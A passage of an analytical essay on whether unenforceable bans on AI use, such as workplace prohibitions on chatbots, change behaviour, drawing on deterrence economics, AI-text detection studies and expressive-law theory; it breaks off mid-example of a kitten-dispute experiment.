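# What unenforceable prohibitions on AI use achieve and what they cost

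## What makes a ban on AI use unenforceable

Employers, scientific conferences, software projects, governments and AI companies all forbid certain uses of artificial intelligence, and most of them cannot see whether people obey. A prohibition is unenforceable when violations are so rarely detected or punished that the threat of punishment alone deters few people. Enforcement can be weak for quite different reasons. Some hold that an unenforceable rule can still change behaviour by telling people what others expect of them, which legal theorists call its expressive effect. Others hold that a rule people break openly or in secret loses respect, burdens honest people and hides AI use from those who ought to know about it.

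In May 2026 an employee of CB Financial Services, the Pennsylvania parent company of Community Bank, uploaded a file of customer names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an unauthorised AI application while preparing a presentation. According to Tearsheet's *Why banks can't policy their way out of shadow AI*, the employee bypassed the bank's approved AI tool and used a personal account. Shadow AI is the industry term for using AI tools at work without the employer's approval or knowledge. That breach became public, but a slightly different one probably never would. Suppose the firm forbids chatbots altogether, and the employee describes the presentation from memory to a chatbot on a private phone, using mobile data, then types the best suggestions into the slides. The firm's network has no record of the exchange, and only the employee knows about it and has every reason not to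 tell anyone.

### Three obstacles to enforcement

A firm cannot enforce a ban on AI use on employees' private phones because it cannot observe that use. If it had a recording of an employee's conversation with the AI, it could discipline the employee immediately.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download and run on their own machines. Its developer may know that someone is putting the model to a forbidden use, perhaps because the person boasts about it online, and still have no way to stop it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can close a user's account, but a developer can't delete a downloaded model from a user's computer, and stopping one user does nothing about the other copies. A court might still punish a user who can be identified, but only after the fact.

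The remaining obstacle is legal, because a rule-maker may detect a violation and punish it, then lose in court. Hu Ning (2026) described such a case in *员工用AI辅助办公被辞退* ("Employee dismissed for using AI to assist with office work"), published in China Youth Daily. In July 2024, Ms Wu, who worked in an insurer's legal department, uploaded a spreadsheet summarising internal audit problems to an outside AI platform to speed up her slides and data analysis. A month later the insurer dismissed her for a serious breach of its rules. The Chaoyang District People's Court in Beijing ordered the company to continue her contract and pay her lost wages and bonus. The insurer had a confidentiality policy and a signed agreement, but no rule that expressly barred outside AI tools and no training on them.

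An express ban might not have been enough for the insurer to win. The presiding judge told Hu that an employer who dismisses someone on this ground must show fault by the employee, breach of a clear rule, and actual harm or a serious risk of it. A ban on chatbots would supply the clear rule, but the employer would still have to prove the rest. Chinese labour law is stricter on this point than the law in most of the United States, where employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a cause. Usage policies, in which AI providers list the purposes their models may not be used for, may also be unenforceable, since contract law determines whether they are binding and on whom.

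### The deterrence condition

Economists have a simple way to put these obstacles on one scale. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. For someone indifferent to risk, who cares only about the average outcome, the assumption reduces to an inequality. The person breaks the rule if

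b > p × F

where b is the benefit of the violation, p is the detection probability (the chance that someone discovers a given violation and traces it to the person who committed it) and F is the cost of the sanction to that person. Use that nobody can observe pulls p towards zero. A court that overturns the sanction does the same to F. With downloaded weights p may be quite high, but F is still small if the user sits beyond the reach of anyone who could impose a penalty.

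An employee might save work worth $50 a week by using a forbidden chatbot and stand to lose $20,000 if discovered, say through dismissal and some months without pay. The threat deters her only if p, the weekly chance of discovery, exceeds 50 / 20,000, or 0.25%. Over a year that comes to about one chance in eight, low enough that most staff would think the firm hardly ever caught anyone. If she risks only a reprimand that she would pay $500 to avoid, p has to exceed 10% a week, which no ordinary office could manage. To deter a colleague who gains $200 a week, the expected penalty must be four times as large.

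So enforceability is a matter of degree, and it depends on the sanction as much as on the monitoring. The same ban, with the same network monitoring, can work in a firm that dismisses violators and fail in one that only talks to them informally. Actual practice seems to lie in between. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) presents results from a survey of 1,250 office professionals at large companies, which the polling firm Wakefield Research conducted for the software company PagerDuty. Digital Today reported from the same survey that more than half of discovered violations ended with informal guidance, while 48% led to formal discipline. If half of all discoveries cost the employee in the example $20,000 and the other half cost her nothing, F averages $10,000 and the required p doubles to 0.5% a week.

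In principle, an authority that finds detection expensive can lower p and raise the fine, F, in proportion without weakening deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) set out this argument, which goes back to Becker, in *law, public enforcement of*, an entry in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics. At a detection probability of 0.05% a week, the employee above would need to face a loss of $100,000. But an employer's harshest ordinary sanction is dismissal, and a conference can do little worse than bar a reviewer. The two factors also may not trade off evenly. Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that a change in the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than a change in the punishment does. If they are right, a severe but rare penalty is a poor substitute for a modest one imposed often.

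Mistakes make matters worse, and in two directions. Suppose the employer investigates each person with probability p, clears a guilty person with probability e₁ and wrongly punishes an innocent one with probability e₂. In the model that Polinsky and Shavell present, the person now breaks the rule if

b > (1 − e₁ − e₂) × p × F

The first error lowers the expected penalty for breaking the rule, and the second raises the expected penalty for obeying it. With e₁ at 20% and e₂ at 10%, the threshold in the example rises from 0.25% to about 0.36% a week. If the two error rates add up to one, the threat deters nobody, however large the sanction. Wrongful suspicion of AI use is common. American Banker's *Rise of 'shadow AI' presents dilemmas for tech leaders* described a study in which about 44% of managers had wrongly suspected employees of using ChatGPT. These suspicions fall short of punishment,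 but most investigations would begin with one.

### Why detection is often improbable

The obvious place to look for evidence is the finished text, and there is a mathematical limit on what anyone can find there. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, treated human and AI writing as two probability distributions over all possible texts. If a text is equally likely to come from either source, even a perfect detector errs at a rate of at least

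½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no text could come from both). At a TV of 0.9 the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time. Cleverer software cannot get below that floor, because wherever the distributions overlap the text does not contain the answer.

Wholly machine-written prose now appears to overlap very little with human writing, and detectors can recognise an essay pasted from a chatbot. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading AI models a single document and asked who had written it. On a collection of about 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people, a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

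The reliability of a flag also depends on how common violations are. Schnell considered a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all essays come from AI, 95% of flagged essays are AI-written. If only 1% do, the figure drops to 16%, because false alarms far outnumber the AI essays caught. This risk has led some universities to give up such detectors. With the newer error rates, and 1% of essays from AI, a flag is right about 99% of the time, but that figure depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles published after the model's release, all of which a commercial detector had labelled human. Some of those flagged may be AI texts that the other detector missed. If they were all mistakes, and the same rate held for essays, a flag would be right only about two-thirds of the time.

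Mixed authorship is harder to detect. When a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose, the leading commercial models that Desai and colleagues tested labelled the prose correctly only about 77% to 81% of the time. Their benchmarks include very light edits, some of which changed a median of 2% of the words, so part of the shortfall involves help that many rules would allow. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 pairs of original and professionally edited documents and found that detectors' false-positive rates differed widely on the same human texts. The same edits also raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. An employer who treats one detector's output as proof is therefore relying on a result that might change with a different detector.

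Plenty of forbidden use leaves no machine-written text. If someone asks a chatbot to summarise a contract and then makes a telephone call, there is nothing for a detector to check. Someone who writes up a model's ideas without AI help is more likely to be caught than before. In a small sample of such documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI's in 98% of cases, though Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. Even a correct result shows only how the words or ideas came about. If the rule forbids putting customer data into a chatbot, proof that a memo came from AI doesn't show whether anyone entered customer data.

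A rule-maker can monitor AI use directly only on equipment it controls. A bank can block public chatbots on its network, but staff can then turn to their own phones and laptops, as the banking consultant Gilles Ubaghs told American Banker. Rafay Baloch, who tests companies' security, similarly told the online magazine of Deel, a payroll company, that employers can lose sight of people who move to personal devices, mobile data or unmanaged accounts. Blocking may therefore lower p for the use that continues, since it moves that use off the network the bank can watch.

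A model that runs on the user's own computer removes one more source of evidence. The provider of a hosted chatbot can record each request that passes through its servers, but a local model does not need those servers, so no company holds a log that an investigator could request. The text also cannot be reliably traced to the laboratory that made the model. The best detectors in the tests by Desai and colleagues identified the right laboratory for about 98% or more of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other laboratories, several of which publish open-weight models.

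### Prohibitions in law and the means of detecting a breach

Legislators may be better placed than employers to detect breaches, since they can appoint inspectors and impose duties to report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) covers the European Union and nineteen countries and territories, including Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. All twenty help to set rules for AI but host no developer of the most advanced models. Five researchers read statutes, guidance, strategies and pending bills and extracted every relevant provision on general-purpose AI, normally as one record per section of a text. They classified each prohibition by its target (a use, a capability or a harmful outcome) and its form (absolute ban, conditional ban, moratorium or restriction). They also recorded whether the text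 named any mechanism for detecting a breach, and counted the absence of one as a finding.

The search found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. A regulator can test a model's capabilities before release but can detect a forbidden use only after it has happened. Of the prohibitions, 56% include nothing about who would notice a breach. Among the rest, over half leave the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, identify any other monitor.

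Of the 39 absolute bans in the collection, 27 name no detection mechanism, a markedly higher share than among conditional bans or restrictions. Schwab and colleagues attribute the difference to where the rules appear. Absolute bans tend to be in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints, ordinary policing or fear for one's reputation, while conditional bans mostly belong to administrative regimes that already have supervisors. They conclude that breaches are least likely to be detected where the prohibition is strongest in form.

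That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the coding supports. The researchers acknowledge that they recorded what legal texts provide for and did not observe enforcement. Criminal statutes seldom explain how the police will find offenders, but people don't generally call burglary laws unenforceable for that reason. The inference is stronger when the forbidden act leaves no victim who would complain and no trace that an officer could follow, as with much private use of AI. The count does establish that many legislators wrote their firmest bans on AI without specifying how anyone would learn of a violation.

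### Where the problem arises

The obstacles combine differently in different settings. In workplaces, AI use is mostly hard to observe, and many employees also doubt the rule-maker's competence. In the PagerDuty survey that Janke presented, 72% believed they understood how to use AI in their job better than the team in charge of it. Scientific conferences that bar AI from peer review rely largely on the word of reviewers who work alone and unpaid, and who sometimes sign an attestation that they followed the rule. Open-source software projects that refuse AI-generated code take contributions from volunteers whose computers no maintainer can inspect. Developers and governments that restrict open-weight models face users who already have a copy. Providers with usage policies can often read a request, but they cannot tell from it who is asking or how that person will use the answer.

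## How a rule can change behaviour without enforcement

When an employer or a conference catches hardly anyone, the expected penalty p × F is close to zero, and people who obey must have some other reason. Becker's inequality has room for such reasons. A person now breaks the rule if

b > p × F + q × S + G

where q is the chance that colleagues or other peers learn of the violation, S is the cost to her of their disapproval, and G is the guilt she would feel even if nobody ever knew. Theorists of expressive law disagree about which of these terms a bare announcement can change. Several of them point to S or G. Others point to b, because what someone gains from an act often depends on what everybody else is doing.

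Suppose an employee saves work worth $50 a week by using a forbidden chatbot. Her colleagues have a 5% chance of noticing in any week, and she would pay $300 to avoid their disapproval. The risk of disapproval is then equivalent to losing $15 a week, so she will keep using the chatbot unless she would also pay at least $35 a week to avoid feeling guilty. If the forbidden tool instead joins video calls to take notes, everyone on the call can see it. Her colleagues are then almost certain to notice, and their disapproval alone outweighs the benefit.

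### Learning what other people approve of

A social norm is a group's shared belief about which behaviour is acceptable, and members uphold it through approval and disapproval. *On the Expressive Function of Law* (Sunstein, 1996) examines how lawmakers might change such norms by making "statements" about how people ought to regard some kind of conduct. If a statement persuades people to think less of the conduct, some of them criticise others for it, and the conduct becomes less common. One case the paper considers is a norm that all or most people dislike. Suppose every student in a seminar would rather write without AI, but each believes the others would find this naive. A ban gives them all an excuse to write without it.

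Sunstein's mechanism requires people to change their minds about the conduct. The legal scholar Richard McAdams proposed an attitudinal theory that doesn't. According to his summary in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), people may learn from legislation or a court's opinion how much the public approves or disapproves of something, and they adjust their conduct because they want approval.

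For this to work, the rule has to be evidence of what people think. An elected legislature usually has some reason to follow public opinion, but a company's legal department can ban chatbots without consulting the staff, so employees may learn from the ban only what the lawyers think. Contributors to a software project would learn far more about one another's views from a vote. The rule must also give at least some people new information. Where everyone already knows that colleagues frown on AI-written reports, a ban adds nothing to S.

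The attitudinal theory requires, above all, that other people's approval depend on what a person does, and they can't disapprove of AI use they never learn about. The theory therefore applies most strongly to AI use that peers can see and least to a conversation with a chatbot on a private phone. It has some force in cases between these, since people sometimes reveal their AI use by accident and co-workers sometimes guess.

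A rule can also change behaviour by giving people information, even when nobody is watching them. Nadler, in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, gives the example of a new seat belt law, from which people can infer what legislators collectively know about the danger of driving without one, as well as what their fellow citizens think. A driver who takes the danger seriously will buckle up even on an empty road. Similarly, an employee who learns from a ban that chatbot providers may retain customer data might stop uploading it, provided that she cares about the customers or fears the consequences of a leak. She also has to believe that the people who wrote the ban know more than she does. Many of the office professionals in the PagerDuty survey presumably would not believe this, since they trusted their own grasp of AI over the responsible team's.

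### Knowing what other people will do

McAdams's main theory concerns coordination, where people want to do what others do. If no custom yet exists about which side of the road to drive on, the government can create one by announcing "drive on the right". Each driver then expects the others to keep right, and so will almost always want to keep right too. The announcement makes driving on the right a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a solution that people converge on without an agreement because it stands out.

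The announcement doesn't have to come from anyone with authority. Schelling imagined a sign in a department store suggesting that people who lose each other meet at the information booth. Two separated shoppers would probably go there even if they thought the management foolish. In one experiment McAdams cites, two players tried to choose the same one of three options. When the experimenters suggested an option, the success rate rose from 40% to 98%. A focal point depends on publicity, because each person must have reason to think the others have received the same message. It doesn't require legitimacy, the belief that a rule or rule-maker deserves obedience whether or not disobedience brings punishment.

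Most real situations involve more conflict than choosing a side of the road, so McAdams turned to a smoker and a non-smoker sitting next to each other in an airport. Each can insist on getting their way or give in. If only one insists, that person gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both give in, they compromise and get 1 each, and if both insist, they have a confrontation and each loses 2. When the smoker gives in with probability r, the non-smoker can expect 2r − 2(1 − r) from insisting and r from giving in, so insisting is better only if r is above two-thirds. A "no smoking" sign can make the non-smoker think the smoker is more likely to give in, and so make the non-smoker more willing to insist. Smokers then anticipate a confrontation and put out their cigarettes, even with no official present.

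If smokers in that airport have always had their way, the sign has to overcome habit, and McAdams regarded the outcome as an empirical question. He did describe how the sign might change behaviour. Suppose the airport marks the 25 worst of its 100 seats as non-smoking, and ten of fifty passengers smoke. Non-smokers move to those seats to find one another, while smokers stay away because better seats are free. The smokers appear to be obeying the sign, although none of them is doing so yet. Travellers who see this may conclude that the old custom no longer applies there, and non-smokers become more willing to object. Until that happens, compliance is fragile, and a shortage of seats could end it.

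Very little of this applies to an employee who drafts a memo with a chatbot at home. She benefits about as much whether or not her colleagues draft by hand, and nobody is there to object, whereas the smoking ban works through the people who breathe the smoke. Labels may even attract the people they are meant to exclude. Smokers had no reason to prefer the non-smoking seats, but a prize for work done without AI would appeal to anyone who thought they could pass off AI work as their own.

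Competition is a more promising case. Suppose two students are competing for a single prize. Each gets 3 if neither uses AI and 2 if both do, because they learn less. A student who abstains while the rival uses AI gets 0. The kind of problem they face depends on what a student gets by using AI alone. If that is 4, each student does better by using AI whatever the rival does, although both would be better off if neither used it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A ban that changes only expectations won't help here, because even a student who is certain that the rival will abstain gains by cheating.

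If the lone user gets only 2.5, perhaps because a hollow victory bothers him or he wants to learn the material, the students face an assurance problem, in which each prefers to abstain as long as the other does. If the rival abstains with probability r, abstaining is worth 3r and using AI is worth 2.5r + 2(1 − r), so he abstains only if r exceeds 80%. A ban could raise his confidence above that threshold if he was already 70% sure, but probably not if he was 30% sure. Legal scholars may have paid too little attention to cases like this one. Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, reports McAdams's finding that over 3,000 law review articles had mentioned the prisoner's dilemma and only 246 had mentioned the three main coordination games.

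Peer review has something of the same structure. A reviewer may spend a whole day on a stranger's paper because she expects similar care for her own, and she may stop if she suspects that a chatbot reviews her submissions. But many reviewers just want to finish, and a machine-written review saves them a day whatever others do. A conference probably has reviewers of both kinds. McAdams made a similar point about drivers, some of whom will cross the line for a good parking spot when the risk to themselves looks small. He concluded that expression produces some compliance without sanctions, but he did not expect this to be enough.

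Coordinating on abstaining from AI is also difficult because students and reviewers mostly can't see whether their rivals abstain, whereas drivers see every day which side of the road others use. Secrecy protects a false belief that everyone is obeying, but it also prevents honest people from reassuring one another, and one credible rumour could undo the expectation of compliance. Gulati's *Compliance on the Cheap*, a review of McAdams's later book on the subject, describes what happens once that expectation has gone. In Gulati's hometown in India, most drivers treat stop signs as suggestions, and a driver who came to a full stop would probably cause an accident because nobody behind would expect it.

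Private organisations can create focal points too, although McAdams thought that law often has the advantages of being better publicised and being the one message that stands out. Rules on AI often lack the second advantage. A scientist may face separate policies from her university, a journal and a funder, and none of them stands out if they conflict.

### Conscience and tipping points

Some people obey a rule because they think they should, and will make sacrifices to get others to obey it. Cooter (1998), in *Expressive Law and Economics*, says that such a person has internalised the norm, and measures the strength of her commitment by the net sacrifice she would make to uphold it. The sacrifice may be the profit she forgoes by behaving well or the unpleasantness of rebuking someone who behaves badly.

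Rebuking a violator is riskier when most people are violators. A passenger who objects to smoking can expect support if only one person in the room is smoking, but an argument if the room is full of smokers. Behaviour can therefore settle at either high or low compliance. In one of Cooter's diagrams, everyone starts out breaking the norm. If a new law persuades at least 31% to obey, people become better off obeying than violating, and obedience spreads until it reaches 75%. If the law persuades only 25%, they gradually lapse until everyone is breaking the norm again. The percentages are illustrative, but the example shows why two similar bans could have very different results. Cooter suggested that smoking bans in American airports and laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their pets succeeded in this way, with most people obeying as soon as they knew about the rule and rude remarks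 bringing the rest into line.

Some groups have no tipping point. When violations become common, violators sometimes suffer more than those who behave well, as when dishonest sellers compete for fewer and fewer customers while honest ones gain loyal buyers. Something similar may happen among illustrators if clients who want hand-drawn work become more loyal to the artists they trust. In such a market, the rate of violation settles at a middle level. On Cooter's analysis, an unenforced law then brings modest benefits at best, and none if nobody respects the law.

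People also need to know who broke a rule before they can punish them informally. Dog owners who walk away from a mess do so in public, but a maintainer who suspects that a volunteer's code came from a chatbot can easily be wrong, and a false accusation may drive a contributor away. Because of these risks, fewer people will uphold the norm. People committed to avoiding AI also can't easily count one another, which makes it hard to tell whether a group is near its tipping point.

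Cooter's second argument is that law can change people's values. A reputation for honesty brings better opportunities, so a person may have good reason to become honest, as long as others can observe character at least imperfectly. But in his worked example, a dishonest person gains nothing by changing until the courts enforce contracts and cheating becomes unprofitable, so the argument gives little support to a ban without enforcement. Guilt about breaking such a ban more plausibly comes from respect people already had for the rule-maker.

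To tip a group into compliance, lawmakers need to know where the tipping point lies and how many people will respond to the announcement, and Cooter thought they seldom do. He warned that failed attempts can produce cynicism, and that law loses respect when it imposes obligations that people find irrelevant or immoral, or that they cannot manage. Staff who need a chatbot's speed to finish their work could reasonably say they cannot manage under a ban on chatbots.

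### What people infer from the ban itself

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole combined penalties, conscience and reputation in one model, which they applied to the rules of a company as well as those of a state. In a simplified version of the set-up that Benabou and Tirole (2011), in *Laws and Norms*, use, a person obeys if

v + y + μ × (H − L) > c

where v is her own motivation to do the right thing, y is the reward for obeying or the penalty she avoids, and c is the cost of obeying. H is the average motivation of people who obey and L that of people who don't, so H − L is the gap in esteem between them. The weight μ measures how much she cares about that gap.

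Suppose motivation, v, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average motivation of those who obey is then 0.5 higher than that of those who don't, wherever the line between them falls. Let the burden of working without AI be 0.8, and set y to zero because nobody enforces the ban. If μ, the weight people place on their image, is 0.6, everyone with v above 0.5 obeys, or half the group. If nobody can see who uses AI, some of that weight may remain, because Bénabou and Tirole allow for people who judge their own character by their conduct. If μ falls to 0.2, only those with v above 0.7 obey, the most conscientious 30% of the group. This is selective compliance, in which conscientious or closely watched people obey while others carry on using AI.

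Approval can matter even when nobody is looking, but only if the person sees the act as evidence of what kind of person she is. A reviewer who thinks that honest scholars write their own reviews may feel ashamed of using a chatbot, while one who regards it as similar to a spelling checker will not.

The model also explains how a rule can backfire. A rule-maker often knows more than the people it governs about how the group behaves or how much harm an act does, so people draw conclusions from the penalty it chooses. If it knows more about harm, a severe penalty suggests that the act is very harmful, which strengthens the motivation of anyone who cares about harm. If it knows more about how the group behaves, a severe penalty suggests that people behave badly. In that case, according to Benabou and Tirole, a rule-maker that wants to show confidence in the group should choose a milder penalty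 than it otherwise would. Employees who receive a stern memo about chatbots may not know which kind of knowledge prompted it, and could conclude either that chatbots are dangerous or that many of their colleagues already use them.

A mild penalty conveys confidence only if the rule-maker could have chosen a harsher one. When everybody knows that a firm can't check private phones, staff can't take the lack of checks as a sign of trust.

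People usually comply less when they learn that violations are common. Bénabou and Tirole call acts that most people do, such as paying taxes, respectable. Failing to do them attracts stigma, which fades as failure becomes more common. *What Is Normal* (Sunstein, 2021) similarly argues that as general behaviour gets worse, acts that people once thought bad come to seem acceptable. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, however, the effect reverses for admirable acts, which few people do. If almost everyone in an office uses AI, giving it up earns honour, and more so when people learn how rare it is. That honour might sustain a few determined abstainers, but it disappears as others join them, so it is a poor basis for a general ban.

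Publicising only good news about compliance won't avoid the problem if people think the rule-maker has the data, because they will take its silence as a bad sign. An organisation that can't observe AI use has a better excuse for silence, but it also can't prove any good news.

### Doubts about the expressive account

In *The Force of Law* (2015), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that law seldom makes a difference without coercion. He doubted the practical importance of the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's "puzzled man", who wants to do right and looks to the law to find out what that is. Schauer thought that most people decide for themselves what they want to do or what is right, and that if a law then changes what they do, it is because of what will happen to them if they disobey. Rasmusen notes that Schauer's idea of coercion includes shaming, loss of reputation and exclusion from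 cooperation with others.

On that definition, the smoker who fears a scene is also being coerced, by private citizens acting on the state's behalf. Nadler objects that if all social pressure counts as coercion, the word loses its meaning. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of a word, but private AI use isolates a factual part of it. When neither the authorities nor anyone else will find out, even Schauer's broad kind of coercion is absent. If people who disagree with a ban still obey it then, Schauer is wrong about them.

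Nadler concedes that when a law conflicts with people's strong convictions, they probably obey it out of fear. A doctor who believes in assisted suicide but does not provide it is most likely afraid of the law. But she argues that such conflicts are rare compared with everyday questions on which people have no opinion, such as whether an independent contractor needs a business licence. People who ask that usually just want to do things properly. Many workplace questions about AI are similar. A new employee may not know whether she may use a translation tool on a client's letter, and a clear rule will settle the matter without any threat. An experienced colleague who has used the tool for two years and thinks the ban is mistaken is much more like Nadler's doctor. A ban can therefore guide people who are unsure what to do while having little effect on the users whose behaviour prompted it.

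In Nadler's theory, people usually interpret a law's message with the groups they feel they belong to, and the group's reaction shapes their own. If she is right, the same ban on AI images could strengthen a norm among illustrators who already regard such images as theft, but seem to a team of programmers like proof that management doesn't understand the technology. The average effect across both groups might be close to zero even if neither group's was. Support from people the group respects may therefore matter more than the ban's wording.

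Causation may also run the other way. Gulati asks whether most legislatures restricted smoking only after the typical voter already knew the risks. If so, the laws followed a change of opinion that would have reduced smoking anyway. Similarly, low AI use in a community that has just voted to ban it is weak evidence that the ban worked, because the people who voted for the ban probably used little AI already.

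Another sceptic, the legal theorist Matthew Adler, doubts a different claim. McAdams argues that what a law expresses can change behaviour. He distinguishes this from the view that a law has value because of what it expresses, whatever its consequences, and places Adler's sceptical article in the literature on that view. Someone who shares Adler's doubts can therefore accept every mechanism described so far. The doubts do apply to a common defence of AI bans, that an institution ought to take a stand even if nobody listens.

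Sunstein holds that lawmakers should not enact a legal statement that has bad consequences, however reasonable or noble it seems. Suppose a ban on AI in peer review persuades the most conscientious 30% of reviewers to spend an extra day on each paper, while the rest keep using AI but stop disclosing it. Whether the ban is worth having then depends on the quality of the reviews, the burden on that 30% and the AI use that editors no longer hear about.

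### Predictions that separate the theories

A conference could test several of these mechanisms by varying how it announces the same ban. It could send half its reviewers a private letter and the other half a message that shows who else received it. If reviewers are trying to coordinate, the second version should work better, because each reviewer can see that the others know about the ban. If they are responding to information about risk or to their own conscience, both versions should work equally well.

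Another test is whether it matters who announces the rule. Information about risk should persuade people only if they trust whoever provides it. Gulati suggests comparing governments by the quality of their research and their resistance to interest groups, and one could compare employers by the competence of their security teams. If a rule works purely as a focal point, trust should matter very little, as with the sign in the department store. Nadler would look at whose side the source is on, and would expect a rule from a respected colleague to change behaviour more than the same rule from an outsider.

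Opinion and behaviour often differ, and researchers can make use of the difference. Suppose 80% of a firm's staff disapprove of AI-written reports and 60% write them anyway. Telling staff that 80% disapprove should reduce visible use if they want approval. Telling them that 60% write such reports should increase use if they care mainly about keeping up with competitors, or if the stigma depends on how rare the violation is. Under Bénabou and Tirole's model, the 60% figure should instead reduce use where abstaining has become admirable.

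Raising the penalty without improving detection should deter little additional use while the chance of being caught stays near zero. If AI use falls anyway, people may have inferred from the higher penalty that the harm is serious, and if it rises, they may have inferred that everyone else is using AI. Where Cooter's tipping points exist, similar groups under the same ban should end up with either high or low compliance, and a group that falls short of the tipping point should slide back over time. Without tipping points, the ban's effects should be small and fairly similar across groups.

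The hardest comparison is between AI use that peers can see and use that they can't. The desire for approval and the fear of a public confrontation should reduce visible use but leave hidden use almost unchanged, or even increase it as users go into hiding. Only conscience, trusted information about harm or a belief about what competitors are doing could reduce both. A researcher would need anonymous reports or aggregate usage data to measure hidden use, and would have to separate people who think the ban is mistaken from those who have no opinion. Schauer's position implies that people who think the ban is mistaken will keep using AI in private much as before.

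## What laws with little enforcement have achieved

Most laws carry both a message and penalties, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Public opinion may also change before the law does, a possibility Gulati raised about smoking bans. Researchers have partly avoided these problems by studying legal thresholds, hypothetical disputes and compulsory voting with trivial fines. The evidence on texting while driving is messier, but secretly using a chatbot at work is more like texting while driving than like the situations in those studies.

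### Judgements on either side of a legal line

A driver with a blood alcohol content of 0.079% is about as dangerous as one with 0.081%, but only the second is breaking the law where the limit is 0.08%. If people judge the second driver much more harshly, the law is the most likely reason, because nothing else changes abruptly at that point. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2021) applied this reasoning in experiments with about 5,800 people in the UK and China.

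Participants read short stories about someone who knew the rule and whether they were breaking it. In one, a shopkeeper sells alcohol to a local vandal who is just over or just under 18. In another, a traveller brings home slightly more or slightly less undeclared cash than the law allows. The other stories were about speeding, drink driving and sex with someone close to the age of consent. No participant saw two versions of the same story, so they couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. They rated how appropriate the behaviour was, and most of them could win £30 by matching the most common answer. The prize gave them a reason to report what they thought other people approved of, which is closer to a social norm than their private opinion.

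Participants rated behaviour on a four-point scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate), with neighbouring answers 0.67 apart. In the British samples, the average rating fell by 0.74 to 1.10, more than one whole answer, when the behaviour crossed the legal threshold in the stories about alcohol, cash and the age of consent. An extra month or €100 that did not cross the threshold made hardly any difference.

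Traffic laws had less effect. The average fell by 0.38 to 0.61 at the drink-driving limit and by 0.27 to 0.78 at the speed limit, and part of this reflected a general tendency to disapprove more as the driver went faster or drank more. Once Lane and colleagues allowed for that tendency, they found no significant jump at the speed limit among British students. Among 248 Chinese students, however, some of the strongest effects were for speeding, and none was significant for drink driving. The weak effect of traffic law in Britain may therefore have more to do with British enforcement or culture than with driving itself.

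Participants might simply have used the legal line to guess one another's answers. To check this, Lane and colleagues gave another 1,554 people stories that also contained an invented line, such as a petition arguing that only speeds up to 75 mph were appropriate. In seven of ten tests, the ratings did not change significantly at the invented line. They fell by as much as at the legal line in only one test, on drink driving.

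The basic result has held up in the United States. Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*, found generally strong effects among more than 4,000 residents of Florida and Texas. *Normative Ambiguity, Social Norms, and the Expressive Power of Law* (2025), based on an experiment with 2,913 people, found that the law changed perceived norms most in ambiguous situations, and less when participants had other information that helped them judge the act. This fits Nadler's view that rules mainly guide people who have no firm opinion yet. A conference might therefore shift opinion more with a rule on whether chatbots may correct a reviewer's grammar than with a rule against letting them write the whole review.

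An unenforceable ban might not have the same effect, however. The laws in these stories carried real penalties, and Lane and colleagues' explanation depends on them. Someone who goes just over the line accepts a risk of punishment that someone just inside it does not. Observers infer that the offender must care less about other people, since guilt and the risk of punishment together were not enough to stop him. In the simpler version of the model that Goerges and colleagues use, if concern for others is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the act does one unit of harm, the loss of esteem at the line works out at

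½ × p × F

where p is again the detection probability and F the sanction. An expected penalty of 0.4 costs the offender 0.2 in esteem, and a penalty that nobody expects to suffer costs nothing. On this account, a ban that nobody can enforce creates no stigma of its own. The survey answers point the same way, since the jumps were generally smaller among participants who thought an offence was hard to measure or easy to commit by accident. Theories in which a law informs people about public opinion don't depend on penalties, but the threshold design rules that mechanism out by assumption, so it can't test them.

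Judging a stranger is also easier than changing one's own behaviour. Some of the people who called 71 mph inappropriate presumably drive at that speed themselves.

### An imaginary dispute over a cat

McAdams's focal point theory predicts that a law without penalties should affect what people do only where they need to coordinate. McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, tested this with a story about a stolen kitten. The participant had adopted the kitten, and a stranger called Morgan later bought it in good faith. A neutral person was looking after it, and the two claimants had to decide at the same time whether to insist on having it or give in.

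In one version, if both claimants insisted, the cat would go to a distant shelter and might be destroyed. The researchers put money values on the outcomes to make the choice clear. Insisting was worth $400 if Morgan gave in and −$200 if Morgan also insisted. Giving in was worth $100 if Morgan also gave in and nothing if Morgan insisted. A participant who cared only about these values should therefore insist if the chance of Morgan giving in is above 40%. In the other version, if both insisted, the cat would go to a responsible owner far away, which was worth $50 to each claimant. Insisting is then worth more whatever Morgan does, which makes the dispute a prisoner's dilemma.

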